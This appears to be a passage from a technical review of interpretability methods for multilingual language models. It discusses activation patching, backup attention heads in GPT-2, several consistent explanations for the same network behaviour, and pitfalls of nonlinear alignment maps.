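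Direct measurements of geometry also leave open whether language and concept interact. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) estimated directions for 28 pairs of languages in Qwen3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and compared them using a measure of angle that corrects for correlations across the vocabulary. Most directions for pairs without a shared language were nearly at right angles, and the remaining overlap reflected how closely the languages are related. Adding such a direction to a model's internal state shifted the log-odds of the answers but gave only limited control over the generated text. The directions came from the vectors that the models use to score output words, so they don't show how middle layers represent language and concept.

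### What it means when nothing changes

A contrast near zero is informative only if each patch works on its own. If the Italian latent fails to change the output language, the combined run has no language change to interact with the new concept.

A patch may have no effect even when the latent carries the information, because later layers can retrieve the same signal from other positions or another component may take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which other components made up for about 70 percent of a disabled component's contribution, so it appeared less than a third as important as it was. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a backup head whose removal reduced support for the correct answer by only 0.05 in the intact model but by 0.31 after they had disabled the name movers. Another head reduced that support by 0.36 in the intact model but increased it by 0.24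 once the name movers were disabled.

For example, the latents that Dumas and colleagues copied from "Buch" in a German–Italian prompt may carry an instruction to answer in Italian but be outweighed by the Chinese instruction at the last token. One could test this by also replacing the last-token latent with one from a prompt that requests no language, at a layer too late for the model to rebuild the Chinese instruction. If Italian answers then became more probable than with word latents from a German–Spanish prompt, the latents from "Buch" would have carried an instruction to answer in Italian that the first experiment did not reveal.

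Patching every suspected location at once reduces the risk of missing a backup, but a larger patch doesn't always have a larger effect. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 heads in the known GPT-2 circuit, the model's preference for the correct name fell by 4.75, but it fell by only 3.68 when they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads. The heads outside the circuit helped the model while the circuit was intact but pushed it toward the wrong name once the circuit was disabled.

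### Several mechanisms for the same results

Even a complete set of interventions may be consistent with several explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts of this network that each reproduced its behaviour perfectly on their own, and these parts had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also searched the network for places that could implement either of two candidate algorithms. In 159 cases, interventions on the algorithm and on the network always had matching effects.

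Networks trained on more functions at once had fewer explanations, up to about four functions. A language model that handles many languages and tasks might also have fewer explanations, but Méloux and colleagues caution that their toy networks differ drastically from such models. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. Someone who only wants to control the output language can use any explanation that predicts what a patch will do. But uniqueness matters when choosing between H1 and H2, because they describe different mechanisms.

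A more flexible search makes agreement easier to find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) studied methods that transform a latent with a learned map and then swap parts of the result. They proved that an unrestricted nonlinear map can match any network that solves a task to any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes, among other things, that different inputs always lead to different latents. In their experiments, language models with random weights reached 100 percent agreement with an algorithm for the Mary-and-John task, even though untrained models can't perform that task.

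The proof doesn't apply when the map must be linear, and it doesn't guarantee that a map will work on inputs outside the data used to fit it. In Pythia 410M, linear maps came close to perfect agreement only once the model was fully trained. The patches that produce "limone" and "书" use no learned map, so this problem doesn't affect them, but it would affect a study that trained a flexible map to find separate parts for language and concept. Such a study should repeat the search on an untrained model and test the map on concepts and languages not used to fit it.

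The four-run contrast doesn't require a learned map either, but different mechanisms can produce the same value. A model that encodes concepts independently of any language could have a contrast of zero. A model that first converts every input word into English could also have a contrast of zero, if it translates from English into Italian and Chinese equally well.
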